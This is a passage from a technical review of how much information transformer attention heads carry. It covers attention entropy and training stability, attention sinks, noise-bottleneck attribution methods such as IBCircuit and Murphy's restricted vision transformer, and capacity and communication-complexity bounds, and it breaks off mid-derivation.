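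Zhai and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup (a period of gradually rising learning rate) on ImageNet classification. The standard vision transformer diverged in seven of them. With σReparam, and without the usual normalisation layers, it converged in all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. For English–German translation, they trained models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, using an existing method for stabilising deep networks. Two of three runs diverged without σReparam and none diverged with it, but the remaining run without it translated slightly better, with a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of 29.2 against 28.0. Fixing the spectral norms without the learned $\gamma$ also made training on ImageNet stable, but accuracy was only 69.8%, so a stable entropy curve is not enough for a good model.

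It is harder to establish whether low entropy causes the instability. Zhai and colleagues tested this by suddenly multiplying all attention scores by ten during training. When they did this at epoch 10, during warmup, entropy in the first block dropped to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the drop was milder and the model recovered, but it ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed model. They still list causation as an open question. The intervention also multiplies the gradients that pass through the scores, so it doesn't change entropy alone.

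Large query and key weights could produce both the low entropy and the instability. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient passing back through the scores scales with the product of the query and key matrices. In a vision transformer that crashed, the largest singular value of this product jumped to around 200,000. According to *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026), the softmax responds most strongly to changes in its scores when the attention weights are near-uniform, and not at all when one token has all the weight, so a sharp softmax is not in itself sensitive.

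### Entropy collapse and rank collapse

Qi and colleagues also found that near-zero entropy can be harmless. In some models that trained normally, each token attended almost entirely to itself, which they call benign collapse. In the models that crashed, the weights were just as concentrated, but many tokens attended to the same few positions. The entropy of individual rows can't distinguish these patterns. With four tokens, the weight matrix has rank 4 if every token attends only to itself and rank 1 if every token attends only to the first, but every row has zero entropy in both cases.

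Rank collapse, an older idea, means that the vectors at different positions become nearly identical. Perfectly even attention causes it because every position receives the same average. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derived both failures from the size of the initial query and key weights. They write the standard deviation of the scores as $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the entropy bound). For very long sequences of dissimilar tokens, the behaviour changes abruptly at $\beta=\sqrt2$, which for 1,024 tokens means a standard deviation of about 3.7. Attention is nearly uniform below this value and the tokens' vectors merge, while above it each row concentrates on a few tokens determined by the random initial weights.

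Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can prevent the merging but not the fixation. According to the theory, models should therefore start with small weights and strong skip connections. Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer BERT-style models from two starting points in each regime, and those that began in either kind of collapse failed to learn. The change is gradual in finite sequences and begins at about half the critical value.

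*Force without transmission* (2026) reports consistent results, with normalised entropy of 0.94–0.99 in rank-collapsed networks and 0.65–0.69 in healthy ones. Very high and very low entropy can therefore both accompany failure. The relation between entropy and rank is not fully settled, however. Zhai and colleagues describe the attention matrix in entropy collapse as high-rank, whereas the matrices in Qi and colleagues' crashed models were both sharp and low-rank.

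### Long contexts

Longer contexts flatten attention, which matters for models that must find one fact in a long document. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million parameters on contexts of 8,000 tokens (8K) and tested them on longer ones. With ordinary full attention, mean entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8K to 7.07 nats at 64K, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 85 tokens at 8K and 1,180 at 64K. Accuracy at retrieving a single planted item fell from 100% to 1%.

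Multiplying the queries by a factor that grows slowly with position, reaching about 1.2 at 64K, halved the rise in entropy and restored accuracy at 64K to 100% without retraining. On the harder task of following a chain of variable assignments, accuracy at 64K reached only 21%, compared with 54% at 8K.

Sparse attention limits how widely a head can spread its attention. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that a head restricted to $k$ tokens cannot have an entropy above $\log k$. But Hu and colleagues found that this limit doesn't guarantee retrieval. They compared two sparse designs, NSA and HiLS, that used the same positional encoding. Between 8K and 64K, their entropy changed by only 0.31 and 0.20 nat, respectively. Yet at 128K, NSA retrieved the single item 9% of the time and HiLS 100%. The difference came from which blocks of text they selected. At 64K, HiLS ranked a block containing the item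 first in at least one layer in 98% of cases, compared with 10% for NSA. Entropy doesn't reflect this difference because it stays the same when the weights are shuffled among the tokens.

### Sharp heads and informative heads

Training can produce low-entropy attention weights even when a head has not found anything relevant in the text. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) attributes a general drift towards low entropy to the optimisation itself. Many low-entropy heads attend to the same token, usually the first, whatever the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

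In a decoder-only model, the first position can attend only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, the vectors at that position are identical for every prompt, in every layer. A head that puts 0.97 of its weight on that position adds nearly the same vector each time, so its output contains little information about the prompt even though the entropy of its attention weights is close to zero.

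Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested how much such heads matter by removing those with the highest average weight on the start marker. Pruning 12.5% of heads lowered average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B. Pruning 25% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy more, from 0.673 to 0.631, and raised perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) from 7.7 to 20.6. Some early heads in Llama mattered despite their high weight on the start marker.

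A sharp head may also add almost nothing, because the value vector it selects is close to zero. A head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that if a sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight and the head's output has length at most $\delta$, then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

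$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With a weight of 0.97, a longest value of 1 and an output no longer than 0.01, the sink's value can be at most 0.041 long. Measurements across several language models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) put the value at the sink at 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one.

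Other sinks have values of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in vision transformers. Setting the sink's value to zero made little difference when it was already small, but changed the final vectors substantially when it was large. Replacing a large value with the one from another image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it. Heads with large sink values thus add something the network depends on, but it is largely the same for every image, so it carries little information about any particular one.

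Diffuse heads have the reverse problem. If all four tokens have the same value vector $v$, the output is $v$ whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to one. The entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 2 bits without affecting the output.

The general point is that attention entropy describes the weights for one input, whereas transmitted information depends on how the output varies across inputs. Suppose the visible tokens are a start marker, "The", "key" or "keys" with equal probability, and "to". The following idealised heads read from these four positions, and any difference in their output counts as information:

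| What the head does | Entropy of each row | Information about singular or plural |
|---|---|---|
| Always attends to the start marker | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always attends to the noun | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Attends to the noun if plural, otherwise to a start marker with zero value | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Attends evenly to four values that are identical in both prompts | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Attends evenly to four values, of which only the noun's varies | 2 bits | 1 bit |

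The head that switches between the noun and the start marker shows that a near-zero value can be part of a signal. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the weight on such a sink as a gate, because the output is approximately the average over the other tokens multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. The gate carries information if it opens for some inputs and not others.

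Even for the weights alone, row entropy is only one of the two terms in a mutual information. If the head picked a single position $J$ at random, with the weights as probabilities, the average row entropy would be $H(J\mid X)$, where $X$ is the input. The mutual information between the position and the input would be $H(J)-H(J\mid X)$. This is 0 bits for a head that always picks the start marker and 1 bit for the head that switches. It is also 0 bits for a head that always picks the noun, although the noun's value vector carries the full bit.

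### Where attention entropy is useful

Attention entropy has several advantages over the estimates of mutual information discussed earlier. It can be computed exactly from the attention weights, without choosing a bin width or training a classifier. Even in a deterministic model, it is finite and varies with what the network has learned. Zhai and colleagues point out that it is also much easier to compute than the curvature of the loss, which requires second derivatives and is the more usual indicator of instability. A sudden fall in entropy during training is a useful warning, even if it is only a symptom of instability.

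Attention entropy can also be used to sort heads by how much of the context they need. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, divided the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B into "rigid" heads, whose entropy stayed below 0.00001, and "dynamic" heads, whose entropy fluctuated. Their method gives rigid heads a small, fixed amount of attention computation and adjusts the amount for dynamic heads as their entropy changes. Combined with compression of stored keys and values, the method made processing up to 2.39 times faster on inputs beyond 100,000 tokens. The average score on a long-context benchmark fell from 48.9 to 48.6 for Llama and from 48.8 to 47.7 for Qwen.

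Calculating every row exactly would have taken too much compute at that length, so they estimated entropy from a much smaller matrix that summarises blocks of tokens. They also found that the same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so a classification made on one set of texts may not hold for another.

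## Measuring what a head transmits by adding noise

Attention entropy describes a head's attention weights, not the vector the head adds to the residual stream. Mixing noise into that vector measures what the head transmits more directly, by showing how much of the original signal the network still needs. Noise also avoids the determinism problem, as long as it is added to every coordinate.

Researchers call such a noisy stage an information bottleneck, after Tishby's principle. Here the bottleneck is used only for measurement, so the method doesn't depend on the disputed claim that ordinary training compresses a network's representations.

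### Replacing a signal with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed the method to explain the decisions of image classifiers. They took a trained network, kept its weights fixed, and replaced the activations $R$ of one layer with

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as $R$, and each coordinate has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The original activation passes unchanged when $\lambda$ is 1, and the next layer receives only noise when $\lambda$ is 0. Matching the mean and variance keeps the next layer's input on roughly its usual scale.

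An optimiser then chooses the values of $\lambda$ for one image by minimising

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_I,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the log loss on the class to be explained, $\mathcal L_I$ is a penalty on the information that survives the noise, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Every $\lambda$ starts at about 0.993, so at first the network behaves almost normally. The optimiser runs ten copies of the image with different noise, adjusts $\lambda$, and repeats this ten times. Where noise does little harm to the prediction, $\lambda$ falls, and where noise would do a lot of harm, it stays high. If $\beta$ is too large, everything becomes noise and the prediction fails.

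The penalty is the KL divergence of the distribution of $Z$ for a given $R$ from the distribution of the pure noise. For a coordinate with the same $\lambda$ on every input, the average penalty is

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\lambda) \text{ nats}.$$

This is 0 when $\lambda=0$, 0.64 bits when $\lambda=0.5$, 3.2 bits when $\lambda=0.9$, and 7.2 bits at the starting value of 0.993. It tends to infinity as $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the noise disappears.

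### Why the penalty is an upper bound

The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the original activations and the noisy ones:

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb E_R\big[D(p(z\mid R)\,\|\,p(z))\big].$$

The distribution $p(z\mid R)$ is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. The difficulty is $p(z)$, the distribution of $Z$ over all inputs, which has no formula because it depends on every activation the network can produce. The method substitutes a fixed distribution $q(z)$, called the prior. To see the effect, multiply and divide by $p(z)$ inside the logarithm:

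$$\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid r)}{q(z)}\right] = \mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid r)}{p(z)}\right] + \mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right].$$

The first term on the right is the mutual information and the second is another KL divergence, so

$$\mathbb E_R\big[D(p(z\mid R)\,\|\,q(z))\big] = I(R;Z) + D(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)).$$

The left side equals the mutual information plus the KL divergence of the actual distribution of $Z$ from the prior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the mutual information.

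Suppose that a head sends +1 or −1 equally often, that the bottleneck adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and that the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of unit variance is half the squared distance between their means, so the KL term is 0.5 nat, or 0.72 bit, for either message. The mutual information is the differential entropy of the received value minus that of the noise, $2.533-2.047$, or about 0.49 bit. The KL term is an upper bound on the mutual information, and here it is too high by almost a quarter of a bit because the received values have a variance of 2, while the prior has a variance of 1. With a prior of variance 2, the bound would be 0.50 bit.

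The gap between the penalty and the information sent can be much larger. The penalty for a head that always sends +1 is 0.72 bit, although its message carries no information. For a head that sends +3 or −3, the penalty is 4.5 nats (6.5 bits), although the message can carry at most 1 bit. Training can reduce this excess if it can adjust both the messages and the noise. Messages of about ±0.95 with noise of standard deviation 0.32 are as easy to tell apart as ±3 with unit noise, but their penalty is only 1.66 bits.

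A low KL value is therefore strong evidence that little information gets through, while a high value is much weaker evidence that a lot does. Schulz and colleagues use this in their central guarantee, which is that the network can make its prediction without information from a region of the image that scores zero. But as they acknowledge, the unmodified network may still use that region. For example, if two heads copy the plural from "keys", the optimiser can replace one with noise and lose little, even though the original model adds both outputs to the stream.

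### Noise in trained networks

Schulz and colleagues tested the method on two convolutional image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and it outperformed ten other ways of scoring image regions in five of six settings. In one photograph, the monkeys' faces provided up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree almost none. After optimisation, the network usually assigned the target class a probability near 1. Schulz and colleagues took this as a sign that the noise had removed only evidence against that class. The loss rewards confidence in the target, so the result shows what is enough for a confident prediction, but not necessarily how the original network used the evidence.

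Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, were the first to apply the method to transformers. They added noise after a whole layer of BERT, not to separate heads, and summed the KL divergence over the coordinates of each token to get a score for that token. To check the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell in the original model, without the bottleneck. They compared the method with integrated gradients, which uses the sensitivity of the output to the input, and LIME, which fits a simpler model around each example:

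| Dataset | Noise bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Entailment (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

The bottleneck gave the largest drop on every dataset except news topics. Results also depended on which layer received the noise. On film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores, and Jiang and colleagues suggested that layers 8 and 9 encode the most important information for the prediction. This is hard to accept as a claim about mutual information because, by the determinism argument, the review can still be identified from every layer. More likely, noise separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones better in some layers than in others.

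The same problem appears in vision transformers. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that inserting the bottleneck at different depths gave different explanations of the same decision. For one image, adding noise in an early block highlighted a barrel, while adding it in later blocks highlighted the top or bottom of the wheels. No layer was consistently best across images.

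Hong and colleagues solve this by adding noise in several layers at once, with one shared $\lambda$ for each image patch. On a standard vision transformer, this lowered the deletion score from 17.2 to 13.0. The score measures how confident the model remains as the highest-scoring pixels are removed, so lower is better. The penalty covers only the first noisy layer, because they assume that the mutual information between successive noisy layers shrinks with depth. This does not hold in general, because noise added in one layer becomes part of the signal for the next, which may pass it on almost perfectly. Still, a patch with a shared $\lambda$ of 0 is pure noise in all these layers.

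### Scoring the heads of GPT-2

All of these methods score parts of the input. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, apply the noise to individual attention heads instead, to find which ones a trained GPT-2 model needs for a particular task. Each head has a single $\lambda$ that applies to every prompt in the task:

$$\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

The optimiser adjusts all the $\lambda$ values together to minimise the KL divergence between the original and noisy models' predictions, plus a penalty on the information that the heads retain. The heads with the highest $\lambda$ form the proposed circuit, meaning the part of the network responsible for the task. Matching the original predictions avoids the image method's bias towards overconfidence. Adjusting every head at once also partly accounts for interactions that a researcher could miss by removing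 one head at a time.

Bian and colleagues tested two tasks for which earlier researchers had proposed circuits by hand. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The noise method recovered the known heads better than competing methods on indirect object identification. On the greater-than task, it did worse than ACDC, an automated method that removes connections between components one at a time. They suggest that the greater-than task is harder for their method because it has many correct answers.

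They also gave each connection between components its own $\lambda$. Selecting connections this way beat the competing methods, including ACDC, on both tasks. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, circuits made of 30,000 to 70,000 of the model's about 2.2 million connections favoured the right name more strongly than same-sized circuits found by a gradient-based method.

*IBCircuit* ranks heads but does not give a number of bits for each one, because its penalty combines the noise weights of all heads in a single sum. Removing the penalty made the method only slightly worse at recovering the known heads in the name task, while removing the term that matches the original predictions made it much worse. The ranking therefore seems to depend mainly on whether adding noise to a head changes the prediction.

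Other recent work uses a bottleneck near the attention heads for different purposes. *VIB-Probe* (2026) compresses the outputs of all heads in a vision-language model within a separate classifier that detects hallucinations. This limits what the classifier receives, not what the heads pass to later layers. *TAB* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) inserts a layer with a single attention head after the usual multi-head attention, so that people can inspect and change which image patches the model uses. Its bottleneck limits the total attention weight rather than the number of bits transmitted.

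### A separate bottleneck on 36 heads

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) built the bottlenecks into the model before training. The model was a small vision transformer with 12 blocks of three heads each. Its final classifier takes the average of all patch vectors as input, so the model still works without attention. In that case, no information passes between patches, and each patch contributes independently to the classification.

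Each head has its own bottleneck. For each patch, a small encoder network takes the head's output $\Delta$ and computes a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for every coordinate $k$ of a message. The model draws a random message $z$ from these Gaussians, and a decoder network maps it back to the size of the original output. The usual output matrix then adds the result to the patch's residual stream. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, so the cost of a message in nats is

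$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\sum_k\big(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\ln\sigma_k^2\big).$$

Training minimises the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the sum of these costs over heads and patches:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}} + \beta\sum_{\text{heads, patches}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Murphy trained a separate model for each value of $\beta$, each for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A higher $\beta$ penalizes communication between patches more heavily, and a $\beta$ of zero applies no penalty.

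When the penalty is zero, the message is pure noise with the same distribution for every patch, and the decoder can learn to ignore it and output a constant vector. A head can therefore write the same vector everywhere without penalty, much like a head that always attends to the start marker. The penalty also covers any information that a head takes from a patch and writes back to the same patch. Training should discourage this, because the feed-forward layers can process a patch's own information without penalty.

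### How much communication improves accuracy

Without attention, the model classified 69.2% of validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified transformer. Both figures are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Removing all communication between patches therefore lowered accuracy by only nine points on this task, and for most images the models gave similar predictions whether communication was unpenalized, heavily penalized or absent.

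A small amount of communication produced much of the gain. With about one nat for every ten patches, summed over all heads, accuracy was one to two points higher than without attention, and with about one nat per patch it was roughly two points higher still. Over much of the range, accuracy increased in proportion to the logarithm of total communication, so each further gain of equal size required several times as much communication. With $\beta$ at zero, the model came within about one point of the unmodified transformer, so the bottlenecks themselves may slightly reduce accuracy.

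The image has 196 patches, so one nat per ten patches is about 20 nats per image. Identifying one of 100 classes takes only 4.6 nats. The total can be larger because it counts the same message again for every patch that receives it, and because it is an upper bound.

Murphy also found that, without attention, the votes of a single image's patches were often spread over more than 50 classes, measured as an effective number that gives less weight to rare votes. As the penalty on communication was reduced, the patches gradually agreed more and their individual votes became less extreme. Accuracy also changed gradually.

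### The heads that transmit first

The penalty left many heads transmitting almost nothing. Murphy counted a head as active if its message to at least one validation patch exceeded 0.01 nat. One head was active with $\beta=10$, four with $\beta=4$, 14 with $\beta=1$, and all 36 with $\beta=0.01$. "First" here refers to the models with the largest $\beta$, not to the order in which heads develop during training.

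With $\beta=10$, the active head was in the last block. For 99% of patches, its message carried less than 0.5 nat, and most patches received nearly the same default update. The message effectively used one coordinate, so Murphy could sort patches by the sign of the number they received. Patches with strongly negative messages tended to belong to repeated patterns, which suggested that the head's message to a patch indicates whether similar patches appear elsewhere in the image.

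Murphy tested this idea by choosing a random patch in each of 1,024 images and pasting copies of it in 4, 16 or 64 other places. The more copies there were, the more negative the head's message to the original patch became, and the attention weights highlighted the copies. In the $\beta=4$ model, one head also responded systematically to repetition, but another did not. Pasting copies also covers up other parts of the image, and if this alone had caused the effect, one might have expected the second head to respond as well.

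To compare heads more generally, Murphy estimated how much information their messages share. Let $X$ be the identity of a patch among all patches in the validation set, and let $U$ and $V$ be the messages it receives from two heads. Because the noise in the two messages is independent,

$$I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) - I(X;U,V).$$

If both messages identify the same property of a patch, the second adds little to the first, so the shared information is high. These estimates replace the fixed prior with the average distribution of actual messages, so they estimate mutual information itself rather than the upper bound from training. Murphy then rescaled the result so that 0 means no shared information and 1 means the two heads distinguish patches in the same way.

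The active heads in three separately trained $\beta=10$ models agreed closely, and all three appeared to respond to repetition. Heads with partly similar messages appeared in the $\beta=4$ and $\beta=1$ models. But when Murphy compared all four active heads at $\beta=4$ with the 14 at $\beta=1$, few pairs were strongly similar, so lowering the penalty on communication did not simply add heads to an otherwise unchanged set.

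A version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, *Transformers as Communication Systems*, extends the experiments to self-supervised learning, in which the model learns from images without class labels. It also examines how the model distributes information across depth, heads and patches. The analysis is still at the component level, because it measures what attention writes to individual residual streams.

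### Noise after training or during training

Training with noise changes the weights of the model that researchers want to explain. Adding noise after training, often called post-hoc noise, keeps those weights but gives later layers inputs they never received in training. Suppose two coordinates of a head's output are always equal in the trained model. Independent noise preserves the mean and variance of each but makes them differ. If a later layer responds to that difference, the noise could disrupt the prediction. The optimiser would then assign the head a high $\lambda$ to reduce the noise, even if the task did not need the head's information.

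Post-hoc noise can also give misleading amounts, because a network trained without noise need not make important differences large. Suppose one coordinate is near +1 or −1 depending on some irrelevant property, and whether the subject is singular or plural shifts it by only ±0.01. To transmit about half a bit about singular or plural, $\lambda$ must be about 0.99, and the measured amount is then 6.6 bits. An encoder like Murphy's could leave out the irrelevant property and enlarge the small shift before adding noise, which would reduce the measured amount to about 0.50 bit for the same half bit.

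Despite these problems, post-hoc scores can still be useful, because researchers can check them without adding noise. Jiang and colleagues deleted tokens from the input of the original BERT, and Bian and colleagues compared the heads they had identified with circuits that others had found by different methods. Such checks can confirm that a component matters, but not how many bits it transmits. They can also introduce unfamiliar inputs of their own, such as a film review with a tenth of its words missing.

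Training with the noise avoids this mismatch. Later layers learn to use noisy messages, and the penalty in nats bounds the information that passes through the working model. But, as with the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, the result is a different model. A transformer penalized for every message may learn to do more in its feed-forward layers, or to send summaries that an ordinary transformer would never compute. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each level of communication requires a complete training run.

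How far Murphy's findings apply to ordinary vision transformers is therefore an open question. The agreement between training runs shows that strong restriction reliably produces the repetition head, but the weak similarities between the $\beta=4$ and $\beta=1$ models suggest that heads can change function as restriction eases. Researchers cannot apply the measure of shared information directly to an unmodified transformer, because its heads send no random messages. The copying test needs only a head's output, so researchers could use it to look for a repetition head in an ordinary model, but Murphy applied it only to three heads from the restricted models.

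## How much an attention head can carry, and in which directions

Adding noise to a head gives an estimate of how many bits it sends on one set of inputs, but not how many it could send on others. A head that copies whether the subject is singular or plural to the position of "cabinet" sends at most 1 bit, though its architecture might permit a thousand, and it might write that bit along a single direction of the residual stream. Researchers find the maximum number of bits by counting the outputs a head of a given size can produce, and they find the directions by decomposing its weight matrices.

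### Counting possible outputs

A head in GPT-2 small averages value vectors with 64 coordinates. If the computer stores each coordinate as a 16-bit number, the average can take at most $2^{64\times16}=2^{1024}$ different values. Its entropy, and therefore its mutual information with the prompt, is at most 1,024 bits. Multiplying the average by the head's fixed output matrix cannot add information about the prompt. This bound holds for any training, text or attention weights.

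The bound is also very loose. 1,024 bits is enough to specify 65 arbitrary tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, but the active head in Murphy's most restricted vision transformer sent almost every patch less than one bit.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a bound that grows more slowly with the width of the head. They study state tracking, where a model must follow an exact state through many steps, such as the order of 16 items after a series of swaps. For $H$ heads of width $d_h$ and a context of $L$ tokens, they put the number of bits that one attention layer can read at

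$$O\big(H\,\log_2 L\,\sqrt{d_h}\big).$$

For one head of width 64 and 4,096 tokens, the expression is $12\times 8=96$. The true bound is 96 times a constant that the theory does not specify, so the head is not necessarily limited to 96 bits.

The factor $\log_2 L$ is the number of bits needed to pick one of $L$ positions, which is 12 bits for 4,096 positions. This is correct for a head that reads a single position. A head that averages two positions equally has about 8.4 million pairs to choose from, which takes 23 bits, although the pair may not be recoverable from the average.

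The square root is an assumption, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that value vectors at different positions are nearly uncorrelated, and that averaging them leaves about $\sqrt{d_h}$ directions that a later layer can tell apart, or 8 out of 64. The first assumption does not imply the second. Multiplying the two factors also treats each of the 8 directions as if it had its own address, but all coordinates of a head's output share one row of attention weights. If a head always reads the previous position, all its information is in the value vector, and only the assumption about distinguishable directions limits how much information the head can carry.

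Finally, adding up the information in each head assumes that the heads are roughly independent. Two heads could jointly carry information that neither carries alone, which would make the sum wrong. Guo and colleagues think this unlikely for state tracking because they measured a correlation of only 0.08 between heads, but they don't rule it out.

Even if the bound holds, it does not explain why models fail at these tasks. With 96 heads of width 128 and a context of 128,000 tokens, the expression comes to 18,425 bits, while the order of 16 items takes only 44.3 bits to specify. OpenAI's GPT-4o still solved only 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. Guo and colleagues conclude that total capacity is not the constraint and suggest that the usable bandwidth at each reasoning step shrinks as attention entropy rises. But they estimate that the rise in entropy they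 measured supplies only about 11% of the growth in errors that their error model needs, and they have not derived that model from the capacity bound. They also have not tested the bound's dependence on the square root of head width, because the four models they used to study the effect of size all have heads of width 128.

### Why several heads can store more relations

A head also has to find the right position to read from, and its query and key matrices determine how well it can do that. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations between tokens these matrices can store. The bits here are stored in the weights, which stay the same for every prompt, rather than sent by the head.

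In Adler's task, Relational Graph Recognition, a fixed graph has $m$ items and $m'$ arrows between them, for example from each country to its capital. The layer receives some of the items and must find the arrows among them, so if it receives France, Peru and Paris, it should link France to Paris and nothing else. The simplest version of the model has no value vectors, and the layer links two items if the dot product of query and key exceeds a threshold in at least one head. The limited resource is the total key dimension $D_K = h\,d_k$, the number of heads times the width of each. Twelve heads of width 64 have the same total as one head of width 768.

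A counting argument gives a lower limit on this budget. If items have embeddings of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers, the query and key matrices have $2\,d_{\text{model}}D_K$ entries in total. With $b$ usable bits per entry, there are $2^{2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K}$ possible settings, and each one yields a single graph. To be able to store any graph with $m'$ arrows, the layer therefore needs (leaving out the few bits in the threshold)

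$$2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K \;\ge\; \log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}.$$

For a fixed $b$, this means $D_K$ must grow at least in proportion to $\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$. If each of 512 items points to one other item and no two share a target, specifying the links takes about 3,870 bits. With embeddings of 64 numbers, $D_K$ must then be at least 31 if each entry holds one usable bit, but only 2 if each holds 16. Adler also proves a version that doesn't fix the number of bits, but assumes that the scores of true and false links differ by a set margin and that the weights stay within a set size.

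This limit depends on the total key dimension and not on how the heads divide it. The case for several heads comes from interference. When there are more items than embedding dimensions, the embeddings have to overlap, and a head that looks for one item also responds weakly to others. In Adler's construction, a head responsible for $B$ items has a signal of about $d_k$ and noise of about

$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k\log m}.$$

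The signal exceeds the noise only if $d_k$ is at least proportional to $(B/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$, where $B$ is the number of items the head handles. One head that handles all $m$ items therefore needs a width proportional to $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$. If $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads handle $d_{\text{model}}$ items each, every head needs a width of only about $\log m$, and the total width is proportional to $(m/d_{\text{model}})\log m$. For 512 items in 64 dimensions, splitting the items among heads reduces the total width by a factor of about 8, up to constants. With a softmax, the reduction is smaller by a factor of about $\log m$.

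Each item here has only one target, so the common explanation for multiple heads, the need to attend to several places at once, can't apply. However, the comparison covers only single heads built on the same plan, and Adler notes that it does not rule out a better design for one head.

Training experiments fit the theory fairly well. On one-to-one graphs of 64 to 512 items, the smallest total key dimension that gave nearly perfect results was roughly proportional to $m\log m/d_{\text{model}}$ ($R^2=0.944$), and the heads that achieved it were only 5 to 24 wide. A single head often failed at every size tested.

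Adler then trained a complete transformer block on a two-step lookup task with 6,144 tokens and GPT-2's own embeddings. With a total key dimension of 512, blocks with several heads reached near-perfect accuracy. Single-head blocks with a key dimension of 256 or more either collapsed to near-zero accuracy or got stuck at about 81%. The collapses suggest that one head is also harder to train, so capacity alone can't explain this result.

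### From limited bandwidth to impossible tasks

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. Suppose two people each have a string of 15 bits, and the second must decide whether the strings are equal. If the first person sends only 14 bits, at least two of the $2^{15}$ possible strings produce the same message. When the second person holds one of those two, they can't tell from that message whether the first person holds the same string or the other one, so they must sometimes decide wrongly.

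*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) uses arguments of this kind to show that a single bit of precision can matter. For every $p$, and with a suitable input format, a small one-layer transformer can compare two strings of $2p-1$ bits if its numbers have $p$ bits, but not if they have $p-1$. For example, it can compare 15-bit strings with 8-bit numbers but not with 7-bit numbers. The construction has one value coordinate, and it uses the numerator of the softmax average to compare one half of the strings and the denominator to compare the other. Two 8-bit numbers have 16 bits in total, which is enough for 15-bit strings, but two 7-bit numbers have only 14.

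With more layers the problem is much harder, because later layers can use what earlier ones have gathered. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first such limit for decoder-only models that does not rest on an unproven conjecture. They cut the prompt into segments and imagine that a different player holds each one. At any position, a head's output before the output matrix is

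$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

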